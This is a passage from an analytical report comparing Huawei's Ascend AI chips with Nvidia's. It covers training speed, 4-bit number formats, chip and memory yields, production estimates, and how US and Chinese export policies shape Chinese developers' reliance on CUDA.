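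A smaller model, the size of Pangu Ultra MoE and trained on 13 trillion tokens, would need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth as many. At the same assumed MFU, 10,000 Ascend 950DTs could train it in about three weeks. DeepSeek used a similar amount of computing to train V3, which was good enough to worry American developers. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a useful and competitive model on Ascend even if it could not match the largest American runs.

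The speed of training matters as well as its scale. A laboratory with 100,000 950DTs would need a year to do this run once. With the same number of B300s, it could do the run five times in that year, or use the extra time for experiments. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that their research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. Recent gains in serving do little to speed up pre-training, which depends mostly on how fast the chips do arithmetic, as TecnoAndroid points out.

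### Whether fewer bits would help

A developer can also speed up training by using a lower-precision number format such as FP8. The 950DT's rated speed in FP8 is 1,034 TFLOPS, and the 353-day run would take 187 days if MFU stayed at 30%. But the H100 gains just as much from FP8, and its run would take 73 days. MFU also tends to fall on both chips with FP8, because communication and other work don't speed up with the arithmetic.

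In 4-bit formats, the 950DT is rated at 3.7 times its BF16 speed, but training becomes much less stable. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a block of numbers has to share a scale factor. If one number in the block is very large, the small ones round to zero, which loses information needed to correct the model's weights. Huawei's HiF4 format gives each block of 64 numbers one shared scale, then finer adjustments for groups of eight and four.

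Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, compared HiF4 with the industry format MXFP4 and Nvidia's NVFP4. They trained three models with up to 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each. With the best settings for each format, the final loss was higher than in BF16 by these amounts:

| Model | HiF4 | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
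| OpenPangu-1B | 1.25% | 1.26% | 1.75% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.85% | 0.99% | 1.44% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 0.88% | 0.99% | 1.55% |

Taghian and colleagues put little weight on the small margin between HiF4 and NVFP4, which could be due to chance. The formats differed more in how much they depended on stabilising techniques. On the smallest model, HiF4 without any such technique finished 1.55% above BF16, a better result than MXFP4 with three. NVFP4 failed to train unless the software first rescaled each table of numbers as a whole.

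The study could not measure how fast 4-bit training would run, because the Ascend 910B3 chips it used can't calculate in 4 bits. Instead, the software rounded the numbers to 4-bit values and did the arithmetic in BF16, which shows how the model would learn. Taghian and colleagues say that no chip supports HiF4 yet and that no Ascend chip supports MXFP4 yet, although the published specifications of the Ascend 950 list MXFP4.

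Between 77% and 96% of the arithmetic in the three models used 4-bit numbers. If the rest stayed in BF16, the arithmetic would still run 2.3 to 3.3 times as fast overall at the 950DT's rated speeds. The higher loss would cancel some of that gain. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, making up for a 1% higher loss takes roughly 22% more computing.

The main uncertainty is how 4-bit training behaves over long runs. Pangu Pro was trained on 260 times as many tokens as the models in this study, and Nvidia's researchers have reported instabilities that appear only late in 4-bit training. The techniques for preventing them don't carry over from one format to another. Random rounding, which makes errors average out over many steps, helped NVFP4 once the tables were rescaled, but on its own it raised HiF4's loss by 4.56 percentage points. A team that can train in 4 bits on Nvidia chips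 would have to rework much of its method for HiF4, even after porting every kernel.

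## How many Ascend chips can be made

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, Epoch AI estimated in September. Together they will have less than 4% of the rated computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, whereas it would have trouble selling them if poor software were the main limit on Ascend. The company admitted this shortage at its Connect conference in September 2026, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have also raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs have gone up, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Strong demand doesn't prove that developers like Ascend's software, because many of them can't lawfully buy better chips. But better software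 wouldn't increase sales while Huawei has more orders than it can fill.

### From wafer to finished chip

A finished Ascend 950 needs two working logic dies, working memory and a package that joins them. The scarcest of these sets the output.

SMIC makes the logic dies on a process called N+3, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes as 7-nanometre-class. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC has to print a fine pattern in several passes, which slows production and leaves more room for error. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, at below 50% for this class of chip, compared with 90% at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Large dies do worse because each is more likely to contain a defect:

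Share of dies that work = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 mm² work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, and 35% of dies the size of the 950's. A standard 300-millimetre wafer would then provide enough good dies for about nine 910Cs or 31 950s, ignoring waste at the edges. Each 950 is slower than a 910C in BF16, but a wafer of 950s would provide more than twice as much computing power. McGuire thought the drop in speed might be a sign that SMIC was struggling. It may also have been a sensible way to get more computing power from a process with low yields.

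At 31 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would need about 35,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies it started from about 20,000 a month, or 240,000 a year. Some of those wafers go to phone processors and other companies' AI chips, and the real yield may be lower than in the example. Even so, logic dies don't look like the tightest limit this year.

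Huawei's earlier output is a poor guide to how many Ascend chips SMIC can make. McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the world's supply, and the US tightened controls on sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024. China's best hope for a domestic supply is CXMT, the country's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. In October 2026, Reuters' sources said only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, an advanced type, met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. The Standard reports that CXMT was going ahead with limited production anyway because Chinese chipmakers were so short of memory.

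The more layers a memory stack has, the more likely it is to contain a faulty one. If one bad layer ruins the whole stack, a 25% yield for eight-layer stacks means that about 84% of layers work, and a 70% yield means that about 96% do. With 84% of layers working, the yield for 12-layer stacks would be only about 13%. This may be why the 950DT systems on Huawei's product pages have 96 GB of memory per chip instead of 144 GB. Epoch AI thinks the 96 GB version uses four stacks of eight layers and the 144 GB version uses four stacks of 12.

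Speed is also a problem. The 950DT needs 1 TB per second from each of its four memory stacks. HBM3E can provide up to about 1.2 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, but one of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation in tests. CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry. Its main business had a gross margin of nearly 85% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, so moving wafers from ordinary memory to low-yield HBM probably reduces its profit.

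China is stronger at the last step, packaging, which joins the logic and memory. Firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for decades, and US controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding dies together, though they do cover tools for filling the vertical connections inside a stack with metal. Epoch AI assumes 80% of packages work. Each failure wastes good logic dies and scarce memory, so at that rate Huawei needs a quarter more HBM for every finished chip. Packaging will also get harder. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the performance Huawei plans to add by 2028 has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

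### Counting chips by their memory

Because memory is the tightest limit, Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips that would be enough for. The last column of the table converts Epoch AI's median estimates into computing power, at about 0.51 H100-equivalents per 950 (in FP8) and 0.79 per 910C (in 16-bit arithmetic). These rates reproduce Epoch AI's total.

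| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

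Nvidia's output for the year is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as powerful on average, so the total computing power of Nvidia's output is about 26 times that of Huawei's.

Chips with foreign memory provide about 43% of Huawei's total, and most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. The size of the stockpile is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million 16 GB stacks that Chinese firms bought before the controls took effect, or 166 million GB. It estimates that Huawei had used about 122 million GB by the end of 2025, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million GB would supply 280,000 Ascend 910Cs at 160 GB each (128 GB in the finished chip, plus the allowance for failures). The remainder would supply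 only about 150,000 chips if Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, and 410,000 if it had received 90%.

The smuggling estimate is even weaker. Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors, converts the excess revenue into an amount of memory at $15 per GB, and calls the result "highly speculative".

News since September makes the figure for Chinese HBM look optimistic. In the autumn CXMT was only about to begin limited production of HBM3E, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. In November Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume, and that Huawei doesn't say who makes the memory it designs. If none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM were made in 2026, Huawei's computing power would fall from 3.8% to 3.3% of Nvidia's. Within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, it could be as high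 as 6%.

### How the estimates compare

Estimates of Huawei's output have differed by a factor of four. Several of the 2025 estimates come from McGuire, who collected other people's figures before making his own. The Wall Street Journal's figures come from 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, and its 2025 figure follows from that article's statement that shipments would double in 2026.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
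|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | |
| SemiAnalysis, finished chips | 200,000–300,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Wall Street Journal, July 2026 | about 750,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |

If the later figures are right, the US government's estimate for 2025 was too low by a factor of four, and McGuire's deliberately generous case was about right. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to have as many as 1.5 million dies but too little HBM to use most of them. It seems to have been right that HBM was the bottleneck but to have underestimated how much foreign HBM Huawei could get.

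Huawei's computing power as a percentage of Nvidia's has been easier to estimate than the number of chips Huawei makes. For 2026, McGuire estimates under 3% in one case and about 4% in the other. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8% falls between them. Each Nvidia chip performs so much better that even doubling Huawei's output would change the percentage by only a few points.

The Journal's figure of 750,000 for Huawei's latest chip is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate. 聯合新聞網 reports it as the planned output of the Ascend 950, whereas Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI apply it to the 950PR alone. If it covers both the 950PR and the 950DT, Epoch AI has the right total but counts about 320,000 too many 950s, and older chips must make up the difference. Huawei's expected revenue also seems low for 1.5 million chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips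 in 2026, which is only $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. The 950PR should be cheaper, and chips that Huawei keeps for its own data centres may not count as sales, but the true number of chips could also be lower.

### Chinese memory through 2028 and beyond

Epoch AI models how many chips Huawei could keep making with only Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of that memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more. It also assumes XMC produces an amount equal to a tenth of CXMT's output, all for Huawei.

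The result is just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. The reason for the gap changes along the way:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

By 2028 Huawei would have far more memory, but Nvidia's chips would do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. More HBM would therefore help less than it does now. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

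The 1% figure leaves out the 950PR because that chip probably doesn't use HBM. Including it, Huawei's 2026 output using Chinese memory is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's. Huawei could keep making such chips if HBM stays scarce, but they are slow at decode and nothing in its roadmap suggests it plans to. The 2028 comparison depends on the memory of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI assumes is 256 GB but could be anywhere from 192 GB to 1 TB. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia stays more than 20 times ahead. If SMIC's dies or packaging ran short before memory did, Huawei would make fewer chips than the model predicts.

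Epoch AI also tried two scenarios that favour Huawei. In the first, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. This would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible, and would raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's. In the second, China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and turns 30% of them into HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. That calculation depends on guesses about a chip whose specifications Huawei hadn't published.

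Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is more hopeful about the end of the decade. He told investors that limited production capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028 but would probably ease considerably within five years, 聯合新聞網 reports. Chinese manufacturers plan to raise output of advanced logic wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. But SMIC would still be making 5- to 7-nanometre-class chips, so the expansion would increase the number of chips more than the power of each one.

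### How much software can matter

The comparison so far uses rated computing power. What the chips actually deliver also depends on their utilisation:

Effective share = rated share × (Ascend's utilisation ÷ Nvidia's utilisation)

Huawei's rated share in 2026 is 3.8%. If we assume that Ascend chips reach only 60% of Nvidia's utilisation, Huawei's effective share is 2.3%. Software as good as Nvidia's would then raise Huawei's useful output by a factor of 1.7 at most. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed utilisation.

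| Ascend's utilisation relative to Nvidia's | Effective share of Nvidia's output | Most that equal software could add |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5% | 2.5× |
| 60% | 2.3% | 1.7× |
| 75% | 2.9% | 1.3× |
| 100% | 3.8% | nothing |

With equally good software, Huawei would still need 26 times as many chips to match Nvidia.

DeepSeek found that the 910C reaches 60% of the H100's performance. Because the 910C has only about 76% of the H100's rated speed, this implies a relative utilisation of 79%, higher than the assumed 60%. For pre-training, the figure is 75%, based on an MFU of 30% for Huawei's Pangu model and roughly 40% for Nvidia chips. In serving, Ascend may have no shortfall by this measure, because the 950DT's output relative to the B200's in DeepSeek's tests was higher than its relative rated speed. But that was partly due to the 950DT's memory, and DeepSeek had tuned the code for one model.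 A typical developer with less help could do much worse than 60%.

Better software would still help Huawei's customers a great deal. If Ascend chips achieve 60% of Nvidia's utilisation, matching Nvidia's utilisation would help those customers as much as raising production from 1.5 million chips a year to 2.5 million, without using more wafers or memory. On these figures, though, manufacturing accounts for nearly all of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia.

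### What one laboratory needs

Huawei makes enough chips for several large training clusters, and a laboratory needs only one. Chinese media calculated that training a model with 2 trillion parameters would take about 30,000 Nvidia H100s or H200s, or the same number of Ascend 950s, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*. The Ascend figure looks too low. The 950DT has about half the H100's FP8 speed, so matching 30,000 H100s would take nearly 60,000 of the Huawei chips even with equally good software. That is less than a fifth of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

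There is some precedent for a Chinese cluster of that size. According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, Meituan, best known for food delivery, said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips. Those chips weren't necessarily Huawei's.

The argument gets weaker as models grow. Liang has told investors that DeepSeek plans a model with 8 trillion parameters. If it used the same share of its parameters for each token and trained on the same amount of text, it would need four times as much computing. Training it in the same time would take nearly 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, most of a year's production at the 2026 rate.

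DeepSeek's reported order of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for its data centre in Inner Mongolia is at least half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 950DT output for 2026. Bloomberg expected that output to be in the low hundreds of thousands, according to Outlook Business. Huawei also has other customers to supply, so filling the order could take more than a year. At the time, DeepSeek planned to use the chips mainly to run models. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, the site, at Ulanqab, may begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan.

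The 160,000 chips would amount to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. By coincidence, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the same estimate for Huawei's whole data centre at Horinger, in the same region, based partly on satellite images of the buildings and their cooling equipment. Horinger is one of the largest data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the computing power of the largest in the US, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to the Wall Street Journal's report in the Hindustan Times. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after Huawei opens a building designed for 100,000 Ascend 950s.

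Horinger's current computing power is less than a tenth of what Huawei will produce in 2026 alone, so most Ascend chips must be elsewhere. In a leaked record of a meeting with investors, relayed by 杨, Liang complained that the US concentrates its resources in perhaps three laboratories, while China spreads its own across more, leaving each with less. He expected the number of Chinese developers to shrink. If it did, a few laboratories could have much larger clusters without Huawei making extra chips.

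China's leading laboratories are currently short of computing power. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use of an updated version, the Hindustan Times reports. DeepSeek restricted its chatbot in November to free capacity for training. Huawei's limited output doesn't fully explain these shortages, because both companies also depend on Nvidia chips that they can't freely buy.

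According to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, Liang estimates that China is six to 18 months behind the US and blames most of the gap on a lack of computing power. He also told investors that DeepSeek had received 16,000 Ascend 950s, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. He said this was too few to train its next model but enough to help Huawei get its software working. 聯合新聞網's *陸國產AI晶片落後美兩年 DeepSeek梁文鋒* reports that he thinks the hardware and software of Chinese chips are fine and the only problem is capacity. Liang was raising money at the time and works closely with Huawei, so he had reason to play down the software problems. But DeepSeek has done more than almost any other company to make Ascend usable, and it still can't get enough of the chips.

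## Whether restricting Nvidia sales weakens or preserves the lock-in

Restrictions on Nvidia's chips push Chinese developers off CUDA only if they stop developers from using those chips. Until late 2026 they often didn't, because developers bought weaker Nvidia chips that the rules still allowed or rented the best ones in other countries, and the same CUDA code ran on both. Since 2025 Beijing has also held back Nvidia purchases that Washington had approved, so the US can't preserve the lock-in just by agreeing to sell.

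### The rules of 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. BIS said in a later press release that the controls aimed to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make those most important for military advantage. The 2022 rule covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on it. CUDA code still ran on the H800, so the rule gave developers little reason to port their code to other companies' chips.

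The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, a chip's computing power divided by its die area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the much slower H20. Chinese companies could no longer order the best chips through affiliates abroad, and many began renting computing power in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

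In December 2024, BIS added controls aimed at the chips that might replace Nvidia's. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new categories of controlled goods and changes to eight others, covering high-bandwidth memory, chip-making equipment and related software. The stated purpose was to limit China's ability to "indigenize the production of advanced technologies", according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. Huawei built many of its 910Cs with memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled before the controls took effect.

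A ban on Nvidia chips gives developers a reason to move to Ascend, but a ban on the memory that Ascend needs limits that shift away from Nvidia by reducing the supply of Ascend chips.

### Beijing holds back the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant the licences. If access to Nvidia chips were enough to keep China on CUDA, Chinese buyers should then have started buying the H20 again.

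The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. State media then called the chip unsafe and outdated, and the authorities barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. In September the same regulator told companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed to stay within US limits. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that several had planned to buy tens of thousands.

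The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200. When President Trump cleared it for sale in December 2025, US officials seem to have concluded that sales could slow China's push for chip independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, which is close to Huang's argument. Officially, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, instead cites US leadership in AI as the reason for the change and doesn't mention CUDA.

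The rule limits both speed and volume. It measures speed by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak TFLOPS × number of bits in the format

BIS now decides case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. It used to presume that it would refuse. TPP is calculated using the number format that gives the highest result. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, but the B300 doesn't, at about 54,000 and 8,000. The exporter must also certify that shipments to China won't exceed half of those to US customers.

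BIS kept that presumption for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese firm could hope to get H200s for use in Shanghai but not in its own data centre in Malaysia. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that BIS rejected applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

Beijing's response to the H200 changed several times. In January 2026 Chinese authorities told customs agents that the chip wasn't allowed into the country and companies not to buy it unless necessary, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. By the end of the month they had approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026) reports. Chinese firms had ordered over two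 million.

In May, none of the H200 chips had arrived. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said this was because buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. The source added that changes on the US side were partly responsible for the pullback, but did not know what those changes were.

Beijing relented in July, when China was short of chips for training. It told companies including DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency.

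By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, together about 5% of the January approvals. China's economic planning agency approves each purchase separately. Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, relays a Financial Times report that Beijing wants companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. Companies may use the chips in Hong Kong, but the city is short of power and data-centre space.

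Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At an assumed $27,000 each, that is roughly 89,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments.

Washington approved much larger numbers. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that 879,000 chips, H200s and a similar AMD chip, were approved between December and May, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested. If all 879,000 were H200s, their rated computing power would match that of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 combined. But so few chips arrived that the episode can't show whether large sales would have kept China on CUDA. It does show that Chinese companies were much keener to buy Nvidia's chips than their government was to let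 them.

### Training abroad on rented Nvidia chips

Renting Nvidia chips abroad gave Chinese developers a way around both governments' restrictions. For example, an operator in Malaysia lawfully imports the chips and rents them out. Engineers in China upload their data and code, train the model with the PyTorch programs and CUDA kernels they already use, and download the weights. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1.6 TB, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 21 minutes. Their company can then serve the model in China on Ascend chips.

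The ban on Nvidia chips has little practical effect on such a developer. It may pay more for computing, but it doesn't have to port its training code. Nvidia's engineers and the wider CUDA community keep fixing the problems it meets. Huawei doesn't learn what would have gone wrong on Ascend, and training is where it most needs that experience.

Rental was already large before 2026. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. The Wall Street Journal later reported, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that many Chinese laboratories had trained their models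 in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. The Business Times reported that it wasn't clear how DeepSeek got access to the Nvidia chips it reportedly used to train V4.

Chinese firms could lawfully rent Nvidia chips from data centres outside China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. But according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS now says that an existing control already required a licence if a Chinese company was the only user of the capacity or accounted for more than half of its use. Some of the largest dedicated clusters may therefore have needed licences all along.

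Rental has one advantage over sales for the US, because Washington can cut off access to a rented chip when policy changes, while a chip already in Shanghai stays there. But the threat of losing access also gives customers a reason to prepare. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reported that the US House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026. Chinese laboratories therefore had ten months' warning before the Commerce Department acted.

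### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world and adds up the capacity of linked sites. It can also cover chips a data centre already has, if the operator starts renting them to Chinese clients on this scale.

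The rule also covers customers who train or supply models for Chinese firms, so a non-Chinese company can't rent the chips and train a model for a Chinese one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. Data centres that already serve Chinese clients above the threshold have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

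It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the US and the exporter files monthly reports.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the same formula it equals about 220 B300s, so three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks just fit under it. That is still a useful amount of computing:

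| Work on 750 H200s, in BF16 at an MFU of 40% | Time |
|---|---|
| A training run the size of Pangu Ultra MoE's (3 × 10²⁴ operations) | about 4 months |
| A training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ operations) | about 53 years |

Small developers, university groups and teams that adapt existing models can therefore keep renting Nvidia chips and writing for CUDA. The founder of an education technology company told The Straits Times that the restrictions had hardly affected firms that build applications. The rule instead affects the few laboratories that train very large models, which are best able to port their training code. If they publish that code, as DeepSeek has done with many of its kernels, porting takes less work for everyone else.

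A laboratory could still rent several smaller blocks from unconnected operators. That would help little with pre-training, because the sites would have to share the work and would then count as linked. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Chinese companies were looking for capacity in the US and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. The sources called this risky and doubted that it would yield clusters large enough to train new models. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expected the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access".

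Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that they expect Chinese laboratories to rely more on domestic chips, The Straits Times reports. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said the restrictions had made everyone more determined to switch. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia predicted that the shift would become "irreversible" once domestic hardware and software worked together. These are statements of intent from the first two weeks, too soon for anyone to have ported a frontier training system. The rule also can't have prompted DeepSeek's plan to train V5 on Ascend, which The Information had reported a month earlier.

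### Two explanations for the porting

One view is that restrictions weaken the lock-in by forcing developers to port their code, and that each port they share makes the next one easier. The other is that China would have built its own chips and software whatever the US did, and that any chips Nvidia sells in the meantime only give China more computing power.

DeepSeek provides the best evidence that restricting Nvidia sales forces firms to port their software to other chips. Its September 2026 libraries could make it "far easier" for firms that still rely on American hardware to switch, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek and Huawei take aim at Nvidia’s formidable moat*. DeepSeek was also helping Huawei develop chips suited to DeepSeek's models, according to an October report by The Information, cited by Exame. Huawei engineers at DeepSeek's offices were reportedly adopting its suggestions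 about calculation and the transfer of data between processors.

If that report is right, a new lock-in may be forming around Huawei, in which models suit Ascend chips and future Ascend chips suit those models. It will probably take years to show, because chip design is slow and Huawei had already announced the main specifications of the Ascend 960. It is also unclear which government's policy was responsible, because DeepSeek would have had the same reason to help Huawei whether Washington or Beijing was limiting its supply of Nvidia chips.

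Code ported to Ascend because of export restrictions also remains useful after they are lifted. If the US allowed B300 sales, a developer with working code for both platforms might well return to Nvidia for training, where it would get more computation for its money. But it could switch back to Ascend with little work, so it would no longer be locked in to Nvidia. That ease of switching would fade if the developer stopped maintaining its Ascend code, because new models need new kernels.

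Other evidence supports the view that Beijing would build its own stack anyway. Huawei released CANN in 2018, four years before the first chip rule. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 just after Washington allowed them. In December 2025 Chinese regulators were also considering letting companies import H200s only if they bought Chinese chips too, according to Tom's Hardware. Under such a policy, Nvidia's sales wouldn't take customers from Huawei.

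Nvidia sales in China wouldn't take much revenue from Huawei at present, despite Huang's warning about a protected market. As long as Huawei has more orders than it can fill, an extra H200 in China doesn't leave an Ascend chip unsold. The sales could still slow the development of Ascend's software, if engineers who would have spent months fixing Ascend training code worked with Nvidia chips instead.

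The table sets the main observations against both explanations.

| Observation | Restrictions force porting | Beijing would build anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Developers trained more than 90% of the Chinese models in one sample, released from 2017 to 2024, on Western hardware | Expected, since they could still get it | Fits, if Ascend wasn't ready |
| CANN dates from 2018 | Not explained by the chip rules | Expected |
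| DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train R2 on Ascend | Expected, since it still had a choice | Fits, since officials had encouraged the attempt |
| Beijing held back the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed them | Fits only if earlier controls had changed Beijing's mind | Expected |
| Companies asked to buy 3.4 million chips | Expected | Fits, since companies and government want different things |
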